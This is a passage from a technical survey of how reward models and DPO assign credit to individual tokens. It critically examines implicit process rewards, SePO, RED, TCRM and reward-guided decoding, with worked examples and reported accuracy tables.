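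There is some evidence that the allocation of reward among tokens changes during training. *Se-DPO* (2026) ranked tokens by the size of their implicit reward at successive checkpoints of a DPO run. The ranking grew closer to the final one as training went on, but the top 20% of tokens at earlier checkpoints had limited overlap with the final top 20%. In a separate run, where the model also learned a credit weight for each token, the early and final top fifths overlapped by 33.6%, compared with the 20% expected by chance. Two models with equal loss but different token scores would be stronger evidence, because these checkpoints fit the data to different degrees. Still, which tokens count as "important" can depend heavily on when training stops.

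### The implicit process reward

Yuan and colleagues offer what looks like a way out. Add up a model's token scores as far as token $k$ and call the sum $q_k$. They prove that

$$q_k = \beta \log\, \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x,y_{\le k})}\Big[e^{r_\theta(x,y)/\beta}\Big],$$

where $r_\theta(x,y)$ is the model's implicit reward for the completed response, without the prompt constant. To compute the right-hand side, sample continuations from the reference model, score each completed response, exponentiate the scores divided by $\beta$, average them, take the logarithm and multiply by $\beta$. This is a *log-mean-exponential*. On this basis, Yuan and colleagues argue that a model trained only on outcomes is a process reward model already, at no extra cost.

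They prove it by induction, but there is a shorter proof. The exponential of $r_\theta/\beta$ is the probability of the response under the trained model divided by its probability under the reference model. The prefix's part of this ratio is the same for every continuation, so it factors out of the average. The remaining average equals the sum of the trained model's probabilities over all possible continuations, which is 1.

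That argument uses no labels or loss, so the formula holds for any two language models, including one with random weights. It also holds for the models that fitted a single comparison. In the model that puts its whole score on the second token, the prefix "A" has two possible continuations. AA is 1.8 times as likely as under the reference model, and AB is 0.2 times as likely. The average of 1.8 and 0.2 is 1, and its logarithm is 0, which is the score this model gives the first A. The formula also holds for the model that puts its whole score on the first token, where the first A scores 0.588. So the proposition guarantees that a prefix score agrees with the model's own scores for complete responses, but not that those scores are right. The average also covers every continuation the reference model might write, and most of them are nothing like the training data.

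Yuan and colleagues also call $q_k$ an exact expectation of the outcome reward. It isn't an expectation in the ordinary sense, because the exponential gives the best continuations far more weight. They use a $\beta$ of 0.05, which makes the effect extreme. Suppose a correct response has a reward of 1 and an incorrect one has 0, leaving aside a constant for the prompt:

| What the reference model achieves from the prefix | Average reward | Log-mean-exponential, $\beta$ = 0.05 |
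|---|---|---|
| A reward of 1 in 1% of continuations, otherwise 0 | 0.01 | 0.77 |
| A reward of 1 in 10% of continuations, otherwise 0 | 0.10 | 0.88 |
| A reward of 1 in 50% of continuations, otherwise 0 | 0.50 | 0.97 |
| A reward of 0.6 every time | 0.60 | 0.60 |

With only two possible rewards, the order of the prefixes is the same whether they are ranked by average reward or by log-mean-exponential, but with intermediate rewards the order may differ. For example, the last prefix has the highest average and the lowest log-mean-exponential.

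A second proposition places $q_k$ between the average reward over continuations and the maximum. Yuan and colleagues take this as a sign of accuracy because, they argue, hard labels (any success counts) overestimate the value, while soft labels (the success rate) underestimate it because a weak policy misses correct solutions to difficult problems. But a number between two wrong estimates can still be far from the truth. If the target is the prefix value under the reference model, the average is correct by definition and any other number in the range is too high. The argument makes more sense if the target is the value under some stronger policy, but the formula doesn't specify which policy.

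One of their experiments shows that success on whole answers constrains token scores only loosely, because two quite different sets of scores worked about equally well. They took a DPO-trained model and dropped the reference model when scoring, which changes every token's score by $\beta\log\pi_{\text{ref}}$. They then chose the best of 64 solutions by comparing each solution's lowest step score. Dropping the reference model changed accuracy from 28.8% to 27.8%, from 57.0% to 57.6%, and from 72.2% to 73.2% for the three models that wrote the solutions.

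### The "optimal" decomposition in SePO

*Selective Preference Optimization via Token-Level Reward Function Estimation* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) makes a stronger claim. It presents a theorem that DPO optimally estimates a token reward that divides the response's reward among its tokens. The paper uses this theorem to justify its method, SePO, which trains a small "oracle" model with DPO, uses that model's log-ratios to score every token in a larger dataset, and then trains the main model on only the selected tokens. SePO selects the highest-scoring tokens in preferred responses and the lowest-scoring ones in rejected responses, about 30% of the total.

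The proof assumes additivity, meaning that the reward for a response is the sum of some token rewards. Any reward for generated text meets this assumption, because the last token can receive the whole reward and the others zero. The last token's reward can depend on the whole response because its prefix contains every earlier token. Every other division with the same sum is also additive, so the assumption guarantees that a division exists but gives no reason to prefer one over another.

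The proof then rearranges the earlier relation as $r_k = s_k + V^*_{k-1} - V^*_k$. It is correct that the intermediate values cancel when this is summed over a response, and that the value of the prompt cancels between two responses. But the final step drops the value terms from each token and calls $s_k$ the token reward, even though those terms cancel only in the sum. In the two-token example, dropping them turns original rewards of 0 and 1 into 0.263 and 0.380, and it turns shaped rewards of 1 and 0 into the same pair. The theorem doesn't define a measure of single-token error under which this result would be optimal.

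Yang and colleagues do caution that the quality of the training data determines how well the scores reflect each token's contribution. That is too optimistic if "contribution" means the reward a token originally earned, since perfect data on all four responses still give 0.263 and 0.380. With poor data, the choice of tokens becomes arbitrary. If SePO kept one token in two, an oracle trained on AA against BB could keep either the first or the second, depending on which of the equal-loss models training produced.

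According to their second theorem, an oracle trained on a random sample of the data should, on average, give a response no more reward than an oracle trained on all the data. The proof assumes that the policies trained on random samples average out to the policy trained on the full dataset. Random samples are representative on average, but training is not a linear operation, so the trained policies may not average out this way. Even if the bound holds, it applies to a response's total reward and doesn't determine the scores of individual tokens.

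### Explicit reward heads

Complete data would determine DPO's token scores because probabilities must add up to 1. A separate reward head has no such constraint, so even complete data would leave its token scores undetermined. If labellers compared all four responses in the two-token example an unlimited number of times, the loss would fix the head's final outputs at 1 for AA and 0 for the others, up to a shared constant. But the output after the first A doesn't appear in the loss. Token scores are the differences between successive outputs, starting from zero for the empty response. An output of 0.5 after the first A therefore gives the two tokens of AA 0.5 each, while an output of 7 gives them 7 and −6.

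Li, Li and colleagues (2024) nevertheless use these differences as token rewards in *RED*. They reason that a model which outputs the total at the end naturally provides a running total before it. They also give two guarantees. The differences add up to the final reward minus the head's output for the bare prompt, and training on them leaves the best policy unchanged because the running total acts as a potential. Both guarantees are correct, but they would still hold if each intermediate output were replaced with an arbitrary number fixed for each prefix. They therefore show that bad token rewards of this kind can't change which policy is best, but they aren't evidence that the token rewards are good. *RED* itself lists as an advantage that the redistribution doesn't have to be optimal.

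A real reward model uses the same network and head weights at every token, so training the last output also changes the earlier ones. The intermediate outputs therefore aren't arbitrary, but they depend on this inductive bias, and only measurement can show whether it produces a sensible running total.

### Random environments

Everything so far relies on one feature of plain text generation: the next prefix is always the old prefix plus the chosen token. An agent that runs searches or talks to users also receives replies it can't fully predict. Oh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training*, worked out what happens to the derivation. When the agent chooses, the value of the next prefix isn't known yet, so the token score contains its expected value, $\mathbb{E}[V^*_k]$, and the sum no longer telescopes completely:

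$$\sum_k s_k = R - V^*_0 - \sum_k\big(V^*_k - \mathbb{E}[V^*_k]\big).$$

The last sum is luck, the amount by which the environment's replies turned out better or worse than expected.

Suppose an agent chooses between two search tools, $\beta$ is 1, and the reference model picks each tool half the time. Finding the right document earns a reward of 1, and failing earns 0. Tool A finds it in half of its searches, and tool B never does. Choosing A has a value of 0.5 and the prompt has a value of 0.281, so the choice scores 0.219. This score is the same whether or not the search succeeds, although the reward minus the prompt's value is 0.719 after a success and −0.281 after a failure.

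This causes trouble for training on whole-trajectory preferences. Under Bradley-Terry, labellers who follow the reward prefer a successful search by tool A to a failed one 73% of the time. The agent's choices are identical in both, so their scores cancel and the model predicts 50%. If the agent also writes a closing sentence, training can assign the score difference to that sentence, and words such as "Here is the document" get credit for a search that succeeded by luck.

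Oh and colleagues prove that the log-ratio of an optimal policy still equals the optimal advantage in a random environment. The advantage is arguably a better judgement of the agent's choice than the reward, because it leaves out luck. The proof requires a policy that is optimal for the KL-regularised objective. Many current training methods rely on clipping and have no explicit KL penalty. For these, Oh and colleagues show only that clipping keeps the policy close to the reference model. This isn't enough to make the log-ratios meaningful, because a small random change to the reference model would also produce a policy close to it, and that policy's log-ratios would be noise.

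The advantage also depends on the old environment. If tool A stops working, choosing it is no longer worth anything, but a score calculated from the old pair of models is still 0.219. A reward of 1 for finding the right document would still be correct. *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) argues more generally that a learned reward that includes a shaping term can lead to the wrong policy once the environment changes.

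## What do a reward model's outputs mean before the last token?

The standard loss for an explicit reward model uses only the output at the last token, so any meaning in the earlier outputs is a by-product of training. To measure that meaning, Nikulkov trained reward models on nine-tenths of a set of 80,000 preference pairs and tested them on the rest. The base models were six Qwen3 models, with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, and Llama 3.1 8B. For each test pair, Nikulkov checked whether the preferred response had the higher output at its midpoint. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. The models trained with the standard loss were right 48% to 60% of the time at the midpoint and 84% to 94% at the end.

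The outputs also change a lot from one token to the next. In the standard Llama model, the mean squared change is 9.18, so a typical change is about 3. In the Bradley-Terry model, a gap of 3 between two finished responses means that people prefer the higher-scoring one 95% of the time. The standard model's outputs are noisy throughout the Fibonacci list with a 10 in place of the 8.

### Guided decoding with full-response reward models

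Some guided decoding methods rely on these outputs. ARGS, published in 2024, appends each of the language model's most likely next tokens to the prefix and runs a reward model on each extended prefix. It adds the weighted reward to the token's log-probability and picks the token with the highest total.

Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Critical Look at Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation* that, because prefix scores are undetermined, they could all happen to be zero, and the reward in this method would then affect only the last token. They also had two people judge which of two cut-off summaries looked more promising. The reward model agreed with them 50%, 43% and 50% of the time for summaries cut at 25%, 50% and 75% of their length, and 80% of the time for full summaries. These figures are very rough because there were only ten pairs at each length, and fewer after ties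 were removed.

Other papers have found that partial scores can predict final scores well. *Fast Best-of-N Decoding via Speculative Rejection* (Sun, Haider and colleagues, 2024) uses an ordinary reward model to drop weak responses early. In one example, a language model responds to a question about how to steal from someone's bank account. A refusal scored 2.92 partway through and 8.19 at the end, while a harmful answer scored −1.88 and then −0.50. Across 1,000 responses to one prompt, the scores after 256 tokens correlated substantially with the final scores. *InCo-DPO* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.81 between scores for the first 100 tokens and for the full response, though some responses were shorter than 100 tokens and so had identical scores. *Adaptive Blockwise Search* (2025) reports that, on 50 prompts, the correlation rises from 0.51 after the first block of tokens to 0.97 after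 the third.

*TreeBoN* (2024), however, tracked a reward model's scores sentence by sentence and called them "chaotic and not accurate". Responses with low partial scores sometimes received very high final ones. In an extreme case from *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (2026), nonsense responses optimised for high reward scored about +7 on average when cut at 1,792 tokens and more than +30 at 2,048.

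These results conflict less than they seem to, because the correlations compare a model's partial score with the same model's final score, while Nikulkov compares the partial score with the preference label. The choice of responses also matters. A refusal and a harmful answer differ from the first sentence, but two competent answers may not differ until much later. The results could also depend on whether the software adds the usual end marker to a cut-off text. If it does, the reward model scores the text as a finished answer, at the kind of position it was trained to score. An output read from the middle of a longer response has no such marker.

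ARGS gives mixed evidence. On a summarisation task, its outputs received an average reward of 1.57 from a separate reward model, compared with −0.11 without guidance. But ARGS always picked the top-scoring token, while the unguided model sampled at random, which may account for some of the gain. In a translation test where both methods picked the top token, ARGS had a lower BLEU score (a measure of overlap with reference translations), at 29.4 compared with 31.7, although the difference was within the margin of error.

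### Training on prefixes

Rashid and colleagues propose training the reward model on prefixes. They cut both responses in a pair to the same length, keep the preference label from the full responses, and apply the Bradley-Terry loss. This raised the average reward on summaries from 1.57 to 2.36. On dialogue, the gain over ARGS was small and not statistically significant.

The label is often wrong if it means that one opening is better than the other, since a winning response can start badly. A lemma in the paper gives it a different meaning. With unlimited data and a sufficiently flexible model, the score $V$ of a prefix should satisfy

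$$\sigma\big(V(p_1)-V(p_2)\big)=P\big(y_1 \text{ beats } y_2 \mid p_1,p_2\big),$$

where $y_1$ and $y_2$ are full responses that begin with the prefixes $p_1$ and $p_2$. The score therefore predicts which response will win.

The proof assumes that some set of scores can reproduce all these probabilities, and often none can. Take three prefixes:

| Prefix | Final reward | Average | Best completion |
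|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 or −6, equally likely | 0 | 6 |
| B | Always 4 | 4 | 4 |
| C | Always 0 | 0 | 0 |

If labellers follow the Bradley-Terry model, responses from A beat those from B 44% of the time, and responses from B beat those from C 98% of the time. To match both figures, A must score 3.76 higher than C, which implies that A beats C 98% of the time, but the true figure is 50%. A more flexible network wouldn't help, because the loss uses only one score for each prefix. Training on all three pairs produces a compromise that depends on how often each pair occurs.

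Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation*, object to prefix training for another reason, and their objection applies to averages as well. Prefix A can lead to the best response of all, with a reward of 6, yet its average is below B's. They argue that a prefix should have the score of its best completion. Searching every completion is impossible, so they impose a rule on neighbouring scores:

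$$V(x,y_{\le k})=\max_{y_{k+1}}V(x,y_{\le k+1}).$$

If this holds at every position, the best final reward passes back to the start of the response. Their model, FaRMA, scores all possible next tokens at once, so finding the maximum takes little compute. Training alternates between fitting preference pairs of full responses and reducing the squared error in this rule. On summaries, FaRMA's average reward was 2.05, compared with 1.56 for their earlier method and 1.46 for ARGS, and generation took 5 minutes rather than about 30.

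Best-completion scores make sense for a search that can find the best completion, but they are a poor guide to what a real policy will do after a mistake. Almost any wrong step can be followed by "that was wrong, the correct figure is 8", so the best completion may be nearly as good after the error as before it. The average score across completions is lower if the policy seldom writes that correction. DPO's log-mean-exponential, with $\beta=1$, gives A a value of 5.31, so it also ranks A above B.

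### Training every output to predict the last one

Another approach, in *Incremental Sequence Classification with Temporal Consistency* (Maystre, Barello and colleagues, 2025), aims for the average. It starts from the fact that a correct forecast must equal the average forecast after one more token. If the next token will raise the predicted chance of success from 60% to 80% on average, the prediction should already be 80%.

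The TC-λ method trains a classifier at every prefix on a mixture of the final label and the classifier's own later predictions. With λ = 1, the target is always the final label, as in Cobbe and colleagues' verifier. With λ = 0, the target is the classifier's next prediction, except at the last position, where it is the final label. Intermediate values of λ give more weight to nearby predictions than to distant ones.

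For comparison, Maystre and colleagues trained ordinary classifiers at the last token only. On one set of medical abstracts, this classifier was 80.6% accurate on full texts but 16.7% accurate after four tokens, barely above the 16.0% from always choosing the most common class. TC-λ reached 33.7% after four tokens. Last-token training can still produce informative early predictions. On news articles, the last-token classifier was 54.4% accurate after four tokens, compared with 25.0% from always choosing the most common class.

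Maystre and colleagues also prove that using later predictions can require much less data than using final labels alone. In their example, a sequence passes through layers with $W$ possible states each, and with enough data, using later predictions makes the expected squared error for a first-layer state $W$ times smaller. This happens because different sequences pass through the same state, so data from all of them improves the estimate for that state. In text, two different prefixes never lead to the same longer prefix, so the two methods give identical estimates in a lookup table with one entry per prefix. Any gain on text has to come from a network's tendency to give similar outputs for similar prefixes. Maystre and colleagues acknowledge that their theory doesn't strictly cover language models.

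Nikulkov's repair, temporally coherent reward modelling (TCRM), applies the same idea to preference pairs. It keeps the Bradley-Terry loss at the last token and adds two terms for each response. The look-ahead term compares every earlier output with the final one:

$$L_{\text{LA}}=\sum_{k=1}^{n-1}\big(r(x,y_{\le k})-\text{sg}[r(x,y)]\big)^2.$$

The smoothness term compares each output with the next:

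$$L_{\text{sm}}=\sum_{k=1}^{n-1}\big(r(x,y_{\le k})-\text{sg}[r(x,y_{\le k+1})]\big)^2.$$

The symbol sg means stop-gradient, so training treats the bracketed number as fixed and moves only the earlier output towards it. The main experiments weight the look-ahead term at 0.01 and the smoothness term at 0.1.

Squared error leads to an average. Suppose a quarter of the responses that begin with some prefix end with a score of 2 and the rest end with −2. If the output at the prefix is $v$, the expected squared error is

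$$\tfrac14(v-2)^2+\tfrac34(v+2)^2=(v+1)^2+3.$$

This is smallest at $v=-1$, the average final score. The conditional expectation of the final score therefore minimises the look-ahead term. The smoothness term leads to the same expectation one token at a time. It moves the output just before the end to the average of the final scores that can follow it, the output before that to the average of those averages, and so on back to the start. An average of averages, weighted by how often each case occurs, is the overall average. Without the stop-gradient, each output would settle halfway between the previous output and the expected next one, so it would lag behind the evidence.

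PPO's value head learns from the same kinds of target. Look-ahead corresponds to Monte Carlo learning, which trains each prediction on the final result, and smoothness to temporal-difference learning, which trains each prediction on the next prediction.

The target in both cases is the model's own final score, since preference data contain no true reward. The average is over the continuations in the training data, where almost every long prefix occurs only once. As with TC-λ, the averaging therefore depends on the network giving similar outputs for similar prefixes.

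### Accuracy at the midpoint

Nikulkov also trained TC-λ (adapted to preference pairs) and the implicit reward models of Yuan and colleagues on the same data. This table gives the percentage of pairs that each method ranked correctly:

| Base model | Standard, end | Standard, midpoint | TC-λ, midpoint | Implicit, midpoint | TCRM, midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 83.9 | 48.0 | 52.6 | 73.6 | 63.5 |
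| Qwen3 1.7B | 86.5 | 52.3 | 54.9 | 75.3 | 57.6 |
| Qwen3 4B | 90.3 | 50.4 | 64.5 | 78.0 | 78.1 |
| Qwen3 8B | 90.3 | 52.0 | 62.0 | 77.8 | 74.3 |
| Qwen3 14B | 93.2 | 60.1 | 86.3 | 79.7 | 88.7 |
| Qwen3 32B | 93.5 | 60.1 | not trained | 78.3 | 88.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 92.6 | 51.1 | 71.7 | 79.8 | 84.7 |

TCRM improves accuracy at the midpoint with almost no loss at the end of the response, where it stays within about half a point of the standard model. The implicit models have the best midpoint accuracy at three of the seven sizes, but their accuracy on full responses is only 78% to 84%. The DPO loss uses a sum of log-ratios with a term for every token, so training affects the first half of a response directly. This probably explains the implicit models' steady midpoint results.

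Each TCRM term also works alone. On Llama, with the best weights tested, smoothness raised midpoint accuracy from 53.4% to 82.1% and look-ahead raised it to 80.3%. Too much weight lowers final accuracy, and Nikulkov justifies the stop-gradient by saying that this drop is faster without it. The look-ahead results show the opposite. At a weight of 1, final accuracy is 72.8% with the stop-gradient and 83.8% without it. Either the labels on the two sets of results are swapped or this reason for using the stop-gradient is wrong.

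The gains are smaller on other data. A TCRM model trained and tested on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons scored 66.1% at the midpoint and 72.5% at the end. A model trained on the main dataset scored 58.0% and 62.6% on the same test.

Midpoint accuracy measures how well a model predicts the final label from half a response, but it doesn't test any single token's score. If token scores are differences in reward-head output, the scores in the first half add up to the midpoint output. Moving a point from one of those tokens to another would change both tokens' scores but not the midpoint output or the accuracy. A model whose prediction never changed after the first word could be as accurate at the midpoint as one whose output fell at each error.

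A prediction can also be accurate before the solution contains any error. On grade-school maths, Maystre and colleagues' verifier distinguished correct solutions from incorrect ones with almost 70% accuracy after eight tokens. Few solutions contain a calculation by then, so the verifier was probably relying on how the solution began.

The outcome of a solution is often nearly decided by its halfway point. *PS-PPO* (2026) truncated solutions to 500 maths problems at the halfway point and sampled 32 continuations from each. For 73.4% of the problems, at least 80% of the continuations were correct. A model could predict the outcomes of these problems well without identifying the steps that decided them.

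### Are TCRM's outputs really expectations?

After TCRM training, the score for the faulty Fibonacci list drops sharply at the 10 and partly recovers over the later numbers. The recovery is compatible with the score being an expected reward. A list with one mistake is better than a list with several, so each correct number after the 10 raises the expected reward. If the reward depended only on whether the whole list was right, the 13 would not raise it.

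Other examples show that these scores are not marks for correctness. When the prompt is a question about the capital of Italy, the response "It is Rome" loses score on its opening words and gains it back at "Rome". Adding "also known as The Eternal City" to "Rome" first lowers the score and then restores part of it, even though the addition is true. Nikulkov notes that a conditional expectation measures the expected outcome, not the intrinsic quality of the prefix. TCRM can still help find errors in maths solutions when trained on suitable data, though less well than models trained on step labels.

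Nikulkov ran three checks on whether the outputs are true expectations:

- The average gap between an earlier output and the final one should be zero. TCRM's early outputs are too low for preferred responses and too high for rejected ones. This is weak evidence against the outputs, because even a perfect forecaster can't know at the start which response will win.
- Prediction error should shrink as the response goes on, and it does. But it doesn't reach zero just before the end, because the end-of-sequence token often causes a large jump. That token adds no content, yet it can get one of the largest token scores.
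- The remaining error should be uncorrelated with the current output. Instead the correlation is positive, so responses with high outputs tend to finish higher still, and responses with low outputs lower still. The outputs don't move far enough in response to the text so far.

The expectation property is therefore only approximate, as Nikulkov concludes.

### TCRM as PPO's value model

TCRM estimates the expected final reward at every token, so it can replace the separate value model that PPO normally trains. In Nikulkov's tests on Llama 3.1 8B, using one frozen TCRM model as both the reward model and the value model cut peak GPU memory from 75.1 to 54.8 gigabytes (27%) and the time per training step from 66.4 to 54.1 seconds (19%). The resulting policy's scores from a separate reward model were comparable to those of a policy trained with regular PPO. TCRM's value estimates were accurate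 from the start, whereas a standard value model needed 20 to 30 steps to become accurate.

A language model also compared the final policies' answers to 1,000 prompts. It chose the TCRM-trained policy's answer 33.7% of the time and the regular policy's 34.3%. The remaining verdicts were ties or depended on the order of the answers. This comparison used a version of TCRM with a small trainable add-on. That version saved as much memory as the frozen one but took slightly longer per step than regular PPO.

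Equal policies are weak evidence that the values are right, because Nikulkov's runs used the full-return estimate of the advantage. This estimate subtracts a value that depends only on the prefix. Ignoring PPO's clipping, that subtraction doesn't change the average policy update, so inaccurate values mainly add noise. The estimate doesn't use the difference between one token's value and the next, which is the token score at issue here. The savings are real, but these runs don't test whether TCRM gives credit to the right tokens.

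### Every token as a complete answer

TCRM trains earlier outputs to predict the final score, so any fault in the final score passes into the token scores. Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) looked for such faults in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*. They gave ten open reward models, with 2 to 27 billion parameters, the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and scored every token in each model's vocabulary as the answer. The vocabulary has about 128,000 tokens for models based on Llama 3 and 256,000 for those based on Gemma.

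The models' rankings differed considerably. One model ranked "LOVE" first and also ranked "sonder", an obscure word coined in 2012, highly. Another from the same developer ranked "freedom" first. The first model gave its lowest scores mostly to slurs and words for violence, while the second gave them mostly to fragments of computer code. The second model also ranked "homosexuals" next to last in its vocabulary. Christian and colleagues suggest that words for minority groups appear disproportionately in the unsafe or rejected responses used for training, so the reward models learned to give the words themselves low scores.

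The scores also depended on how common a word is. Even after controlling for how positive the words were, Christian and colleagues found that five of the ten models gave higher scores to more frequent words. Eight did so when the question asked for the worst thing ever. The researchers suspect that this preference comes from the language models on which the reward models were built.

Each of these tokens was a complete answer, so the scores come from the final position, where reward models are trained. We can't infer from them what "freedom" would contribute in the middle of a sentence. But they show that even a correctly read final score can depend on a word's frequency or its associations in the training data, and a model trained to predict that score at every token would learn the same dependence.

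## Do implicit rewards follow the content or the wording?

An implicit reward is computed from the probabilities of exact words, so two answers with the same meaning can get very different scores. A low token score might mark a false statement or a phrase that training happened to make less likely.

The best-known evidence that these scores follow content is an illustration by Rafailov and colleagues. They used DPO to train Pythia 2.8B, a small open model, on comparisons of whole summaries of Reddit posts. In one post, a job applicant asks for a salary of 38,000 to 45,000 and gets an offer of 38,000 for an entry-level position. They took a correct summary of this post, changed the offer to 250,000 and the job to a management position, and coloured each token by its log-ratio. The altered tokens stood out, even those in the second error, which came after the first, while the other tokens kept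 similar scores.

The paper shows only a few such examples, describes the finding as qualitative and calls for a larger study. A simpler explanation for the colours is that DPO may only have made the model more confident. For example, if it squared the model's probabilities and rescaled them to add up to 1, a word with a probability of 90% would rise to 98.8%, and a word with 10% would fall to 1.2%. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the likely word would score +0.009 and the unlikely one −0.21. An offer of 250,000 is unlikely after that post, so it would get a low score even from a model that had learned nothing about accuracy. Swapping in words that are unusual but true would help to distinguish the two explanations.

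The sign of a score is also hard to interpret. If the reference model writes the text, the average token score at any position is

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[s_k] = -\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta\big),$$

which is negative wherever the two models differ. In the earlier two-token example, the first token scores +0.263 or −0.357 with equal probability, an average of −0.047. Rafailov and colleagues use this to explain why DPO often lowers the rewards of preferred responses as well as rejected ones when developers have first fine-tuned the reference model on the preferred responses. A perfectly good token can therefore have a negative score.

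Two later papers give less encouraging examples. *Bridging and Modeling Correlations in Pair-wise Data for Direct Preference Optimization* (Jiang, Huang and colleagues, 2024) uses a prompt that asks for the numbers 5, 13, 99, 1 and 22 in descending order. DPO's rewards were nearly uniform across the tokens of both answers, although a few wrong tokens, such as a "13" in the rejected answer, scored lower. *Discriminative Policy Optimization for Token-Level Reward Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses a grade-school maths problem. The highest rewards fell on line breaks in both the preferred and the rejected solution, and the amounts that mattered (\$135, \$7 and \$133) received little weight.

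Both papers promote rival methods, and each shows its own method doing better on the same example. The two pictures may not conflict. Chen and colleagues rescaled the rewards to mean 0 and variance 1 before colouring the tokens, which would make small differences in a nearly uniform set look large.

Jiang and colleagues' method gave far more varied token scores than DPO in the example, but it was only slightly more accurate at ranking held-out pairs of whole responses, at 73.6% compared with 72.2%. As the equal-loss models showed earlier, models can rank whole responses similarly while giving different token scores.

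They also found that, during training, the policy gave a low probability to the first token of a wrong stretch of text but much higher probabilities to the tokens after it, because they followed naturally from the first. If the reference model also gives those later tokens high probabilities, their log-ratios will be close to zero. Even a good scorer of this type might therefore mark only the start of an error.

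### What one training step changes

Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, offer a general explanation of why implicit rewards follow wording. They work out how training on one preference pair changes the reward of a different response. To simplify the mathematics, they assume that training changes only the model's last layer and leaves its internal states fixed.

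An explicit reward model multiplies the internal state at the end of the response, $h$, by the weights of the reward head. A training step moves those weights towards the state of the preferred response, $h_w$, and away from that of the rejected one, $h_l$. The reward of a new response with state $\bar h$ therefore changes by

$$\Delta r = \eta\, g\;\, \bar h\cdot(h_w - h_l),$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $g$ is the probability that the model currently gives to the wrong preference. The words of the new response matter only through its internal state. If a paraphrase of the preferred response has a state close to $h_w$, its reward rises, even if the two have no words in common.

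The last layer of an implicit reward model has a separate row of weights for each token in the vocabulary, rather than a reward head. Multiplying a row by the model's internal state gives that token's *logit*, the number the model converts into a probability. If the responses are single words, each training step adjusts the preferred word's row to raise its logit and the rejected word's row to lower its logit, and doesn't change any other row.

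Suppose the model answers a question with "Yes" 50% of the time, "Sure" 30% and "No" 20%, and the labeller prefers "Yes" to "No". In arbitrary units, a small training step has these effects:

| Answer | Probability before | Change in logit | Change in implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 50% | +1 | +0.7 |
| Sure | 30% | 0 | −0.3 |
| No | 20% | −1 | −1.3 |

The probabilities must still add up to 1, so normalizing subtracts the average change in the logits, 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3, from each answer's logit change. "Sure" means the same as "Yes", but its reward falls because some of its probability has moved to "Yes".

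Any other word that never appears in the training pairs loses the same 0.3, whether it means yes or no, so the difference between two such words stays at zero however long training lasts. For single-token responses with fixed internal states, Razin and colleagues prove that the implicit model's accuracy on unseen tokens is exactly 50%, even after it fits the training pairs perfectly. The explicit model can rank unseen tokens correctly if good and bad responses have suitably different internal states.

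In longer responses, every token of the new response interacts with every token of the training pair. Let $a$ be a token in the new response and $p$ the model's next-token probabilities at its position. Let $b$ be a token in the preferred training response and $q$ the probabilities at its position. The training step changes the log-probability of $a$ in proportion to the similarity of the two internal states multiplied by

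$$\rho = \mathbf{1}[a=b] - q(a) - p(b) + \sum_v p(v)\,q(v).$$

The first term is 1 if the two tokens are identical and 0 otherwise. $\rho$ is positive for matching tokens but can be negative for different ones, particularly when each would fit well in the other's place. With "Sure" as the new token and "Yes" as the preferred one, $\rho$ is 0 − 0.3 − 0.5 + 0.38 = −0.42. Tokens in the rejected response have the opposite effect, so we subtract their coefficient. For "Sure" and "No", $\rho$ is −0.12, which gives −0.42 − (−0.12) = −0.3, the value in the table.

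So the tokens at greatest risk are synonyms in similar sentences. Paraphrases of a rejected response can likewise gain reward, because lowering the probability of the rejected words leaves more for the alternatives. Razin and colleagues apply the formula to whole responses, but it adds up a separate term for each token of the new response, so the individual token scores also depend on exact wording.

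### Paraphrases, translations and new subjects

Razin and colleagues then dropped the assumption of fixed internal states and trained whole models. In the first experiment, the prompts asked whether the model agreed with a statement. They wrote four responses that agreed, which were always preferred, and four that disagreed. They trained explicit and implicit reward models from four small language models, with three random seeds each, and tested them on the original responses and on paraphrases.

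Both kinds of model ranked the original responses perfectly. On paraphrases, the explicit models were still 100% accurate, while the implicit models were about 2% accurate. A score that ignored the meaning of unfamiliar words would be right half the time, so the implicit models had reversed the preference, as the formula allows. But the training data contained only eight different responses, so training put little pressure on a model to learn anything except the words.

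The main experiment used realistic data and six language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, again with three seeds each. Razin and colleagues trained one set of reward models on UltraFeedback, a collection of general chat preferences, and the other on RewardMATH, a collection of maths solutions. They had GPT-4.1 reword UltraFeedback's test responses by paraphrasing them or translating them into French or Spanish. For the maths-trained models, the reworded test was the maths part of another benchmark, RewardBench. They also tested each set of models on different subjects, such as maths and code for the chat-trained models.

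| Training data | Test | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | Same kind of data | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| UltraFeedback | Changed wording | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| UltraFeedback | Different subject | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| RewardMATH | Same kind of data | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| RewardMATH | Changed wording | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| RewardMATH | Different subject | 50.5% | 51.7% |

The maths results fit the theory well. Both kinds of model were almost perfect on familiar data, but on the other maths benchmark the implicit models were barely better than guessing. But that benchmark contains different solutions rather than controlled paraphrases, so more than the wording may have changed.

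The chat results are less clear. The explicit models were still more accurate than the implicit ones on reworded responses, but rewording had lowered their accuracy by 8.7 points, compared with 4.4 for the implicit models. Razin and colleagues say that ordinary test responses already differ from the training responses mainly in wording, which would explain why the explicit models were more accurate before the rewording. It doesn't explain why deliberate rewording then hurt them more.

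The implicit models also did better, by almost 10 points, when models trained on chat had to judge maths and code. Razin and colleagues expected explicit models to have no particular advantage there, but they leave the reason for the implicit models' lead to future work. It is therefore too simple to say that implicit rewards follow wording.

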